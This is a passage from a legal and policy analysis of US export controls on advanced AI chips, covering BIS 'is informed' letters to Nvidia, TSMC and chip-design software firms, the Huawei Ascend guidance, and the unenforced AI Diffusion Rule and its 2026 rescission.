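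In July 2024 guidance, BIS (2024) explained that each letter specifies which items or activities need a licence, how to apply, and how BIS will review applications. A company that ignores a letter faces the same penalties as one that breaks a published rule. A company without a letter may still need a licence, because § 744.21 also applies to an exporter that knows its product is going to a military user.

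BIS issues classification rulings and advisory opinions on different questions. A start-up that has designed a chip with a TPP of 2,300, but isn't sure how much of the silicon counts towards performance density, can ask for a classification, and BIS will reply with an ECCN. If it wants to know whether a customer in Malaysia counts as a Chinese company, it needs an advisory opinion. A favourable opinion would help only if the start-up had described the customer's ownership accurately.

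An FAQ can settle questions that matter to a business. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024) reported that BIS used an FAQ after the October 2023 rule to explain that approval under the Notified Advanced Computing exception covers only the exporter that requested it. A distributor selling the same chip would therefore have to notify BIS separately. BIS has also used a note to tell exporters which parts of the published text it still enforces, as in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

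### Red-flag letters

A red-flag letter matters because it changes what the recipient knows, and many EAR prohibitions apply only to someone with knowledge of a violation. The letter does not create a licence requirement.

In early 2024 BIS wrote to more than 20 American companies, listing over 600 foreign parties that had kept selling dual-use goods to Russia. It asked the companies to voluntarily stop shipping to those parties. Carlson and Huneke report in *A Whole New National Security Ballgame* that some companies replied by asking whether they now needed a licence. A BIS official told a conference, with some incredulity, that the companies should have been thinking about the fact that the government had just told them their customers were supplying Russia.

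Carlson and Huneke concluded that a company that carried on should expect BIS and the Justice Department to treat it as aware of a high probability of diversion, unless its checks had shown otherwise. Companies received the list in February, but BIS did not explain until its July guidance that it distinguished between two kinds of letter. It called letters with long lists "supplier list" letters, and asked recipients to look for warning signs in each transaction. It reserved "red flag" for a letter about a particular customer that may already have diverted the type of product the company sells. According to BIS's table of responsibilities, only a "red flag" letter amounts to notice of a high probability of diversion.

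The recipient of a red-flag letter has to find positive evidence that the customer has stopped diverting goods, and record how it reached that conclusion. Otherwise it must drop the sale or apply for a licence. If it goes ahead regardless, BIS will treat the letter as an aggravating factor when it sets a penalty. BIS also makes "Project Guardian" requests, in which it asks a company to watch for a named buyer or an enquiry about a particular product, hold the order and call the local field office. BIS will credit companies that cooperate, even in an unrelated case.

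BIS's list had grown to nearly 700 names by July 2024, but BIS did not publish it and a spokesperson would not explain why, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024). BIS recommended a public database, run by a British research group, that contained many of the same names. A company that got no letter could screen its customers there but couldn't tell which of them the US government had singled out.

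### What ECRA exempts from ordinary procedure

Most federal agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 when they make rules and decide cases. ECRA frees export controls from most of it. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) lists the sections that do not apply to functions under ECRA:

| APA sections | What they normally provide |
| --- | --- |
| 551 | Definitions |
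| 553 | Public notice of a proposed rule, a chance to comment, and usually 30 days before the rule takes effect |
| 554 to 559 | Hearings in individual cases, and safeguards for licence holders such as a warning before revocation |
| 701 to 706 | Court review of decisions that are arbitrary, unlawful or unreasonably delayed |

The exemption does not apply to civil penalties under ECRA or under its rules against taking part in foreign boycotts. BIS can impose those penalties only after offering a hearing on the record. The exemption also does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, but another part of ECRA keeps licence applications, classification requests and enforcement files confidential, so a request for documents may produce little.

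These provisions affect much more than rule-making. A chip company that has waited 300 days for a licence can't use the APA to ask a judge to order a decision. A company that disagrees with BIS's classification of its product under 3A090 also can't use the APA to have a court review it.

ECRA requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and to explain why. This requirement doesn't appear to cover letters or guidance notes, because they don't amend the EAR.

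#### Why Congress made the exemption

The exemption dates to the first comprehensive export control law, in 1949. ACUS's *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), a recommendation from the federal body that advises on agency procedure, gives the two reasons Congress cited: the law was a temporary extension of wartime measures, and its subject was closely tied to foreign policy and national security. The first reason no longer applied by 1991. An excerpt of a study by the National Academies described the export law then in force as the only major one that exempted the Commerce Department from APA court review.

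ACUS recommended repeal, arguing that much of the Commerce Department's work resembled that of other licensing agencies, and that the department could use the APA's existing exception for military and foreign affairs functions when it needed secrecy. Without court review, the department had little incentive to explain itself, and it often met its duty to give reasons for a refusal "in a minimal and uninformative way". ACUS wanted the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit to hear all challenges, and the department to publish classification and licensing decisions that could serve as precedents.

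The older statute had the same exemption as ECRA, but it also said that BIS should, where practicable, propose controls and take comments before they took effect (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*). Congress left that sentence out of ECRA's section on procedure.

Judicial review of purely technical rulings, as ACUS proposed, would expose little secret information and would give BIS a reason to document its engineers' work properly. A court could determine whether a chip's TPP is above 4,800 with two expert witnesses and a datasheet. The best arguments for keeping the exemption are that a judge can't easily assess an intelligence report about a Chinese buyer and that warning buyers of a coming rule lets them stockpile. Both arguments are sound, but they have little to do with classification.

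Repealing ECRA's exemption from the APA might not be enough to bring back comment periods. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared in a notice that a wide range of trade measures were foreign affairs functions, outside the APA's rule-making requirements. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected judges to decide for themselves whether the measures qualified. A former official thought the notice would make little immediate difference to export controls, because ECRA already exempted them.

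#### Challenges that remain open

A company can still sue on the ground that BIS has exceeded the powers Congress gave it. FedEx did so after BIS held it responsible for illegal shipments that FedEx said it hadn't known about. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington considered the claim and ruled for BIS. That year the same court also refused to suspend the Entity List entry of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company. In 2025 the Supreme Court, in a case about nuclear licences, compared this sort of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

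Courts will also usually hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly barred them. A software company might argue that a control on publishing code restricts free speech. That argument would be little use to a server seller, who would more likely have to claim a lack of fair notice. If a case did reach court, BIS could show the judge classified evidence without disclosing it to the other side, under a provision that BIS (2020) added to the EAR. By its terms, the provision creates no right to review.

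The remaining way to challenge a letter is to break the rule and defend the case. A criminal court would have to decide whether the defendant needed a licence, and a company facing a civil penalty could raise the same question at its hearing. Few executives will risk prison to find out whether a letter was lawful. Relying only on a letter, BIS charged Applied Materials over one attempted shipment, and the company settled.

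### The letters to chip companies

Most public knowledge of "is informed" letters comes from filings that companies had to make to inform their investors. These filings describe which products a letter covers and how much money is at stake, but seldom reproduce the letter.

#### Nvidia and AMD, 2022 and 2023

On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it immediately needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022) quotes the company's filing, which also listed its DGX systems. Nvidia said that the requirement covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and link speed, and that about $400 million of sales in the quarter were at risk. AMD confirmed receiving a similar notice covering its MI250 processors, according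 to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants*.

The letter caused a problem that BIS apparently hadn't intended, because Nvidia did some of the H100's development in China and shipped products through Hong Kong. Within a week the government authorised Nvidia to finish the development work and to keep using its Hong Kong facility for a year. An engineer or lawyer at Nvidia could have warned BIS about the problem if it had asked, but BIS corrected it much faster than it could have amended a regulation.

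Six weeks after the letters, BIS published its rule of 7 October 2022. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a lawyer named Fischer described sending such letters as an attempt to get ahead of the slower work of regulating new technology. A year earlier, Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) had called them rare.

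BIS followed the same sequence in 2023. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) records that in July 2023 the government required licences for some A100 and H100 products going to certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East. In October BIS extended its published controls to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It then told Nvidia that the new requirements for the company's main data-centre chips applied immediately, more than three weeks before the rule took effect for everyone else.

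#### TSMC, November 2024

BIS sent TSMC the letter after one of the company's dies was found in a Huawei processor. Reuters reported that the letter stopped TSMC from supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made on processes of 7 nanometres or below. BIS did not say publicly whether Samsung, which could make comparable chips, had received the same instruction.

The foundry rule came about two months later. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as a response to "requests from the public" for more due diligence procedures and did not mention TSMC. Unlike the letter, the rule applied to foundries in general and covered older processes, but it let foundries clear a chip by its transistor count or its designer. Working out those tests presumably took most of the two months.

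#### Nvidia's H20, April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia announced this six days later. The requirement also covered sales to other D:5 countries and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any D:5 country. According to the *2026 Annual Report*, it also applied to any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof".

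That wording closed the memory gap in the October 2023 rule, but it is imprecise for a performance limit. A chip with both faster memory and faster links than the H20 is clearly covered, but one with faster memory and much slower links may not be, since "combination" could mean a sum, a product or something else. Nvidia can ask BIS which meaning applies. A competitor that received no letter has no definition to work from, although by BIS's own account of who is bound, it does not have to comply with the letter.

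Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025). AMD expected to lose up to $800 million over its MI308, a comparable chip. The government granted Nvidia some licences in August 2025, but BIS had not added the H20's limits to 3A090 by early December 2026.

#### Chip-design software, May 2025

In May 2025 BIS sent letters to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three main suppliers of chip design software, requiring a licence for sales to anyone in China. Most Chinese companies had previously been able to buy this software without a licence, and China accounted for about 12 per cent of Cadence's revenue and 16 per cent of Synopsys's.

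Kirkland & Ellis (2025) called this a novel use of the power, because BIS had traditionally named particular entities and was now treating the whole of China as an unacceptable diversion risk. It was less novel than that suggests, because the August 2022 letters had already covered every customer in China, though only for a few very powerful chips and not for an entire category of ordinary engineering software.

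The letters were part of a wider campaign. BIS was also suspending existing licences for civil aviation goods, according to two people quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025). Enterprise Products Partners, a pipeline company, disclosed a letter in the same week as Cadence and Synopsys, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Multiple Companies Disclose Receiving BIS Orders to Halt China Exports* (2025).

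Cadence received its letter on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May, so for six days BIS restricted Cadence but not Synopsys, a close competitor. Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts. On 2 July BIS withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect, after the United States and China had reached a trade understanding. An "is informed" letter is supposed to rest on a risk that goods will reach a military user or be put to some other dangerous end use. It seems unlikely that this risk appeared in May and was gone by July. More likely, the government was using the letters as leverage.

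#### Which letters became rules

| Letter | Recipients | When BIS codified it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | Nvidia, AMD | October 2022, after six weeks |
| July 2023 | Nvidia | October 2023, after about three months |
| November 2024 | TSMC | January 2025, after about two months and in a different form |
| April 2025 | Nvidia | Not codified by early December 2026 |
| May 2025 | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens | Never; withdrawn in July 2025 |

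Until early 2025, BIS used its letters to chip companies as stopgaps while it finished a regulation. In spring 2025, it sent the H20 letter and the software letters instead of writing a regulation. The change coincided with the departure of many of the people who drafted rules. A letter needs much less drafting, because BIS doesn't have to find a definition that works for every manufacturer. But the software letters were clearly a political choice, and the H20 letter may have been one too.

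### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS issued a three-page note about AI processors designed in China, naming Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The note applied to any chip, wherever it was made, that met the thresholds in 3A090 and came from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

The EAR contain no rule against using a Huawei chip. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) gets to something close to one in several steps:

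1. Huawei probably designed the chip with American software or technology, or a foundry made it with equipment derived from American technology. The foreign direct product rules in § 734.9 would then make the chip subject to the EAR.
2. Sending the design files to the foundry therefore probably needed a licence, and so did sending the finished chips back to Huawei, even if both companies were in China.
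3. Unless BIS granted those licences, somebody probably broke the rules in making the chip.
4. General Prohibition 10, in § 736.2(b)(10), forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, store, finance, transport or service an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred in connection with it.
5. BIS has now told everyone that a violation is highly probable, which is enough to count as knowledge.

A data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur that buys Ascend servers from a Chinese dealer could therefore break American law without dealing with an American. BIS advised buyers to confirm with the supplier that BIS had authorised the transfer of both the design and the chip. Huawei is on the Entity List, so the supplier is unlikely to have those authorisations. BIS made one exception, for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse it, which protects firms such as TechInsights.

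#### How the wording changed

BIS said in its original press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It replaced this sentence within days. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted the updated release on 16 May. The version now on the bureau's website, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using Chinese chips. It is still dated 13 May and does not mention the change.

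The new wording is more accurate, since BIS had presumed a violation without proving one. The guidance stayed in place, so China's commerce ministry was right to complain that the adjustment had not changed its substance (CGTN, *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance*, 2025). Law firms continued to read the note as close to a ban. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* described it as "effectively requiring a license for any use". Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* added that none of the usual licence exceptions would help, because General Prohibition 10 needs a separate waiver.

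On 21 May the ministry warned that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might be violating China's law against foreign sanctions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens 'Legal' Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). A multinational with an office in Shanghai therefore risked an American penalty if it used the chips and a Chinese penalty if it cited the guidance as its reason for refusing them.

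#### How far a note can extend a rule

Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran Export Administration, traces the method to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Before then, General Prohibition 10 had mostly affected companies that discovered their own violations and had to leave the goods alone until BIS granted a waiver. In 2022 BIS began publishing a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia illegally, so that no mechanic or fuel supplier anywhere could claim not to know. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) likens this to sending an "is informed" letter to an entire industry.

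The aircraft list had a firmer basis than the Ascend note. BIS named individual planes and had evidence of where each had flown. With Ascend, it made a presumption about a whole class of chips, including some not yet designed. To penalise the company in Kuala Lumpur, BIS could use the note to establish the company's knowledge, but it would probably still have to prove that the company's particular chips were subject to the EAR and that somebody had broken the rules in making them. Proving this would take engineers who could trace a chip to a foundry and its equipment, as BIS had to do with Bosch's sensors.

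According to Lichtenbaum, officials then went further in conversation than BIS had in writing, telling industry groups that most activities with any connection to a covered chip would raise a problem. Under that interpretation, an exporter could be liable for selling a part that someone else would put into a server alongside an Ascend processor, and a software company could be liable for updating a program that supported the chip. He finds the legal basis unclear, because someone who sells a power supply for a server is arguably not using or servicing the processor inside it. Lichtenbaum, whose firm advises exporters, asked only that BIS put its interpretation in an official document and explain the reasoning.

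BIS issued another note on the same day about American chips used to train Chinese AI models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS warned that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training models that might support Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if the company had violated nothing. BIS did not need to argue that the conduct was illegal, because it can list a company for acting against American interests.

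### Speed and secrecy against equal treatment

Nvidia's H20 sales give a rough measure of how much the speed of a letter matters. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s between the start of its quarter in late January 2025 and the letter of 9 April, or about $64 million a day. It was unable to ship another $2.5 billion in the remaining 18 days of the quarter, or about $139 million a day. If BIS had instead proposed the restriction and taken comments for 60 days, Nvidia could have shipped between $3.8 billion and $8.3 billion more at those daily rates, not counting any extra orders from customers stockpiling chips.

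But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also avoid that delay by issuing an interim final rule, as it did with the remote-access rule of November 2026, on which it is accepting comments for 60 days. The main advantage of a letter is that it saves the weeks needed to draft a rule for everyone. That justifies relying on letters for the six weeks between the 2022 letters and the October rule much better than for the 20 months in which BIS has controlled the H20 by letter.

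Secrecy is also less effective than it seems. Nvidia disclosed its 2022 and 2025 letters within a week, so Chinese buyers soon knew which chips they could no longer get. Only the exact text and the government's reasons stayed private, and these would have been more useful to Nvidia's competitors than to smugglers. A privately owned company may never disclose its letter, and its rivals could go on selling a similar product without knowing that BIS considered it dangerous.

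Fischer complained in 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily, that the items in these letters were not on the control list and were "not being treated equally". A control on the list applies to every company that makes such a product, while a letter restricts only the company that receives it. Restricting one company can be fair when no other company makes the product, but it was harder to defend during the six days when BIS had restricted Cadence and not Synopsys.

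A time limit on these letters would keep most of their benefit. BIS could send a letter immediately, but it would lapse after about 90 days unless BIS had published a rule with the same effect. McCaul's amendment is weaker because its time limit starts only when BIS grants a licence under the letter. BIS codified the letters of 2022, 2023 and 2024 in roughly three months or less, so the deadline is realistic if the bureau has enough engineers to turn a description such as "the H20's memory bandwidth" into a numerical threshold. The limit should apply to letters that control a product for a whole country, but not to letters that name a suspected front company, because publishing those would warn the people running it.

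## Eighteen months of an unenforced rule: the AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 to 2026

BIS can impose requirements by letter that are not in the published regulations. In May 2025 it also used a press release to announce that it would not enforce a published rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which it left in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. For the first year of that period, exporters could reasonably disagree about whether they needed a licence to sell Nvidia's best chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

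### What the rule required

Before January 2025, a 3A090.a chip needed a licence only if it was going to certain countries or certain buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the requirement to the whole world and then relaxed it to different degrees for three groups of countries:

| Group | Treatment of 3A090.a chips |
| --- | --- |
| The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan and Britain | Companies headquartered there could buy for sites in the group without a licence, after certifying some facts |
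| Most other countries, including Malaysia | Each buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence; larger sales needed one and counted towards a national limit of 790 million TPP through 2027 |
| Macau and Country Group D:5 | Sales needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse |

A Malaysian company could have bought about 747 Nvidia B200 chips a year without a licence, and the national limit was equivalent to about 22,000. Large data-centre operators could avoid that limit by becoming "validated end users". According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, "universal" users, from the United States and certain allies, could build data centres anywhere except arms-embargoed countries under a single authorisation.

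The rule also introduced the first control on model weights, the numerical parameters set during training. The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights. BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 15 January 2026 for the rest.

### How an older requirement moved

Since 17 November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips were going. BIS had put this requirement in § 744.23(a)(3), among the controls on particular buyers and uses. It covered the powerful chips in 3A090.a and the weaker ones in 3A090.b.

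The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for 3A090.a chips into § 742.6, as part of the new worldwide requirement, and left the requirement for 3A090.b chips in § 744.23. The worldwide requirement covered every buyer, including Chinese-owned ones, so BIS presumably saw no need to keep a separate sentence about them.

That was harmless as long as BIS enforced the worldwide requirement. Without it, nothing in the regulations clearly required a licence for a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary to buy a B200, although the subsidiary's supplier would still have needed a licence or a notification for a much weaker chip. The *AI Diffusion Rule* kept a test based on Chinese headquarters in the foreign direct product rule, but that test only establishes whether a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR, and a separate provision has to impose the licence requirement.

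### The press release

On 7 May 2025, Export Compliance Daily reported, a Commerce Department spokesperson called the Diffusion Rule "overly complex" and promised "a much simpler rule" in its place. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that Kessler had told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation formally rescinding the rule, and that a replacement would follow, but gave no date for the replacement.

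BIS posted two versions of its statement on the rescission. The Commerce Department "announced" a rescission in the web version but "initiated" one in the PDF. The department later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was finished. The Federal Register's record of the rule, which BIS officially titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), links to an entry headed "Rescinding" in the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, so BIS had listed the formal rescission as a planned action.

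### One sale under three readings

Suppose that in December 2025 a server maker has an order from a Chinese internet company's subsidiary in Malaysia for 64 servers, each with eight B200s. The 512 chips come to 18.4 million TPP. Neither the subsidiary nor its parent is on the Entity List, and the server maker has no letter from BIS. Whether it needs a licence depends on how it reads the press release:

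| Reading | Sale to the Chinese subsidiary | Same sale to a Malaysian-owned company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The published text still applies | Licence needed | No licence needed, because the order is below 26.9 million TPP |
| BIS stopped enforcing only what the Diffusion Rule added | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| BIS stopped enforcing everything the Diffusion Rule wrote into § 742.6 | BIS will not enforce the licence requirement | BIS will not enforce any licence requirement |

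Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce Department official, preferred the first reading. At a BIS advisory committee meeting in June 2025, she said she would tell clients "to comply with the rules as they are published", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is ‘Incredibly Unclear,’ Industry Officials Say*. That was the safest course legally, but an exporter who followed it could lose a larger sale to a competitor who trusted the press release.

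The second reading makes the most sense as policy. BIS objected to requiring licenses worldwide, and had no reason to start letting Chinese companies buy B200s. Its press release criticized "new requirements", but the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers was already 18 months old.

The third reading takes the instruction to enforcement staff more literally. Kessler told them not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the only provision that still required a licence for this sale came from that rule. The old requirement in § 744.23 appeared only in a version of the regulations that was no longer in force. Even on this reading, the sale breaks the published rule, and the exporter is relying on BIS to stand by its instruction not to enforce it.

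BIS had early warning of the confusion. At the same June 2025 meeting, Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said that some members did not know whether the chip rules of October 2022 and 2023 were "still applicable". Others had heard that they could still use licence exceptions created by the rule BIS had promised to rescind. Tim Mooney of BIS's Regulatory Policy Division told the committee that some FAQs were coming. BIS did not publicly answer the question about Chinese subsidiaries for almost another year.

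### Why GAO called the press release a rule

In November 2025 Senator Warren asked GAO whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996. That law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress a limited time to reject it by a special procedure. ECRA's exemptions from the APA do not extend to the CRA, a separate statute that uses the APA's definition of a rule.

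GAO answered on 12 May 2026, almost a year after the press release. In decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule because it came from an agency, applied to every company subject to the Diffusion Rule, had future effect and implemented a new policy. GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet reviewable because BIS had taken none of the formal steps needed to carry it out.

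The Commerce Department argued that neither part was final. It relied on a test from the federal appeals court in Washington, under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that the test determines when a private party can sue, whereas the CRA concerns Congress's oversight of agencies. GAO does, however, distinguish decisions from drafts. In 2024 it found that draft guidance from NIST was not a rule because NIST was asking for comments and planned to revise it. BIS, by contrast, had not asked for comments on its instruction to staff and had planned no later step.

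The department also argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The CRA exempts rules about an agency's own procedure if they don't substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. The department cited two earlier GAO decisions that applied this exemption, one on a "zero-tolerance" policy for prosecuting people who entered the country illegally and the other on ending a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico. GAO said those cases were different because immigration law set the migrants' rights and obligations, which the agencies' actions didn't change.

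The BIS announcement, by contrast, suspended licensing, reporting and other duties for an entire industry. GAO compared it to a press statement in which a credit union regulator dropped a requirement to report income from overdraft fees. The Commerce Department had also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

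GAO's reasoning contains some tension. It held that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, which suggests that companies' obligations had not changed. Yet it had exempted a 12-month period in which the Education Department spared student borrowers the usual penalties for missing payments, partly because they still had a duty to pay. The Education Department's leniency had an end date, however, and the department told borrowers who could pay to do so. BIS told companies that the rule was a mistake and would never come back. A company deciding whether to spend $20 million on chips would treat those two messages very differently, so GAO's conclusion is the better one.

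### What Congress could do about it

Under the CRA, the non-enforcement policy could not take effect until BIS submitted it, and BIS had not done so. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained in force "without a legally valid action to exempt compliance". It noted that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a company that made an unlicensed sale in December 2025 could be at risk until December 2030. General Prohibition 10 could extend the risk to anyone who later knowingly financed or serviced the chips. A company could make a strong defense by citing the press release, but it would be relying on a policy that GAO had found invalid.

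GAO's decision mattered mainly because it allowed Congress to vote on the policy, since GAO itself could not make BIS enforce anything. The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* explains that Congress by custom treats the date of such an opinion as the date the agency submitted the rule. Members then have 60 legislative days to introduce a resolution of disapproval. The Senate can pass it by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs. If the President signs it, the policy is void and the agency may not adopt another that is substantially the same.

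Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May, but no vote appears to have followed. The Regulatory Review reported that, by September 2026, only one Democratic resolution based on a GAO opinion about the current administration had reached a vote in either chamber. It concerned a health department policy and failed 50–50 in the Senate.

Congress had good reasons not to attempt a resolution. Trump would almost certainly have vetoed it, and Congress gets only one attempt at each rule. A successful resolution would also have been awkward, because it would have revived a worldwide licensing system to reach a much smaller group of Chinese-owned buyers. And BIS could have kept declining to bring cases without announcing it.

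Warren and six other senators did use the procedure against a different BIS decision. In March 2026 they introduced *Providing for congressional disapproval under chapter 8 of title 5* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a resolution against the suspension of the rule that extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies. BIS had submitted that suspension to Congress as a rule, so the senators did not need GAO's help.

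### The guidance of 31 May 2026

On Friday 29 May 2026, an unsigned paper began circulating in Washington with the warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". BIS posted guidance that Sunday, according to a Reuters report by Freifeld and Potkin.

BIS adopted the second reading. It wrote that the November 2023 licence requirement, now under § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), "continues to apply" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It said its non-enforcement policy covered that provision only for other buyers. BIS was therefore enforcing the same provision against some buyers and not others, and readers could not tell this from the regulations.

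The guidance was supposed to remove doubts about licence requirements, but its wording also created one. Since 2023, chips going to Saudi Arabia had needed a licence because of the destination, whoever owned the buyer. Read literally, the guidance extended non-enforcement to any buyer without a headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country, including a Saudi company in Riyadh. BIS can't have meant this, because it described the uncertainty as limited to countries for which no licence had been needed before the Diffusion Rule.

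BIS also said that, "until further notice", "bona fide operators of data centers" that already had the chips did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing them because of the guidance. Without that assurance, General Prohibition 10 could have made it illegal to repair a server that someone had sold without a required licence. BIS presumably thought some data centres might have such servers.

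Its limits are unclear. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) noted in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator or indicated when further notice might come. "Disposal" may or may not include selling the servers to someone else. BIS also promised nothing to the exporters. In the example above, the Malaysian subsidiary could probably keep running its 64 servers, but the company that sold them would have to consider whether to report itself. Crowell & Moring advised companies assessing possible past violations to look at BIS's voluntary disclosure procedure.

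China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls, although lawyers told the South China Morning Post that the guidance was more a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). Senators Warren and Andy Kim complained that the government had taken too long and wanted Lutnick to testify (BTW Media, *Commerce closes AI chip overseas subsidiary loophole*).

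### What Chinese subsidiaries may have bought

There is no public count of the chips that went to Chinese subsidiaries between the press release and the guidance. A chip industry source with "deep supply-chain knowledge" told Freifeld and Potkin that the number was in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought Chinese companies had "very likely" bought them in large numbers.

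If the source was right and the chips were mostly B200s, even 200,000 of them would total 7.2 billion TPP. That is about nine times the national limit the Diffusion Rule would have set for Malaysia, and more than 200 times the TPP of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But the estimate comes from one anonymous person, and Freifeld and Potkin gave no shipping records to support it.

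Nvidia's case gives some reason for doubt. A company official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for Nvidia, because a letter from BIS already required it to get licences for such sales. But Nvidia's chips usually reach data centres inside servers that other companies build and sell, and a company without its own letter had only the regulations and the press release to rely on. AMD, whose chips could have reached data centres the same way, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

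BIS could check part of this using export filings. Exporters shipping controlled chips from the United States have to file the ECCN and the recipient's name, and an analyst could match those names to Chinese parent companies. Servers shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia usually don't appear in U.S. filings, so BIS would need the manufacturers' sales data.

The bureau's spokesperson insisted that the requirement had been in place since 2023. But members of the administration spent the following week arguing over whether their own policy had created a loophole, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* describes their concern that Chinese firms had bought the chips legally.

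BIS is right that the published text required a licence throughout, so "legally" goes too far. But BIS had publicly said it would not enforce the text, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an exporter who relied on that statement had wilfully broken the law. In practice, there was a gap of about 12 and a half months.

McGuire pointed to a second gap that the guidance left open, this one for chips that foundries make to a customer's design. The foundry rule presumes that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a, but this matters only if supplying a 3A090.a chip to that customer requires a licence. For a design firm in Singapore that concealed its Chinese owners, the licence requirement came from the unenforced worldwide provision, so TSMC arguably had less reason to investigate. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to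 buy* noted that TSMC had reportedly sold out its most advanced processes through 2028, which would have limited how many chips a front company could order.

### The formal rescission

BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 555 days after the press release, as part of the rule on remote access to computing power. It described this as formalising the earlier announcement and stated that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". That is hard to reconcile with the guidance, in which BIS said it was still enforcing § 742.6 against Chinese-owned buyers. The two statements are consistent only if "the AI Diffusion Rule" means just the parts of the rule that were new.

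According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed the control on model weights and several licence exceptions, but kept an exception for companies that make advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for such chips. It restored the licence requirements for the country groups that had needed licences before January 2025, and also required licences for Malaysia and four other countries. Exporters could again learn from the regulations which countries needed a licence.

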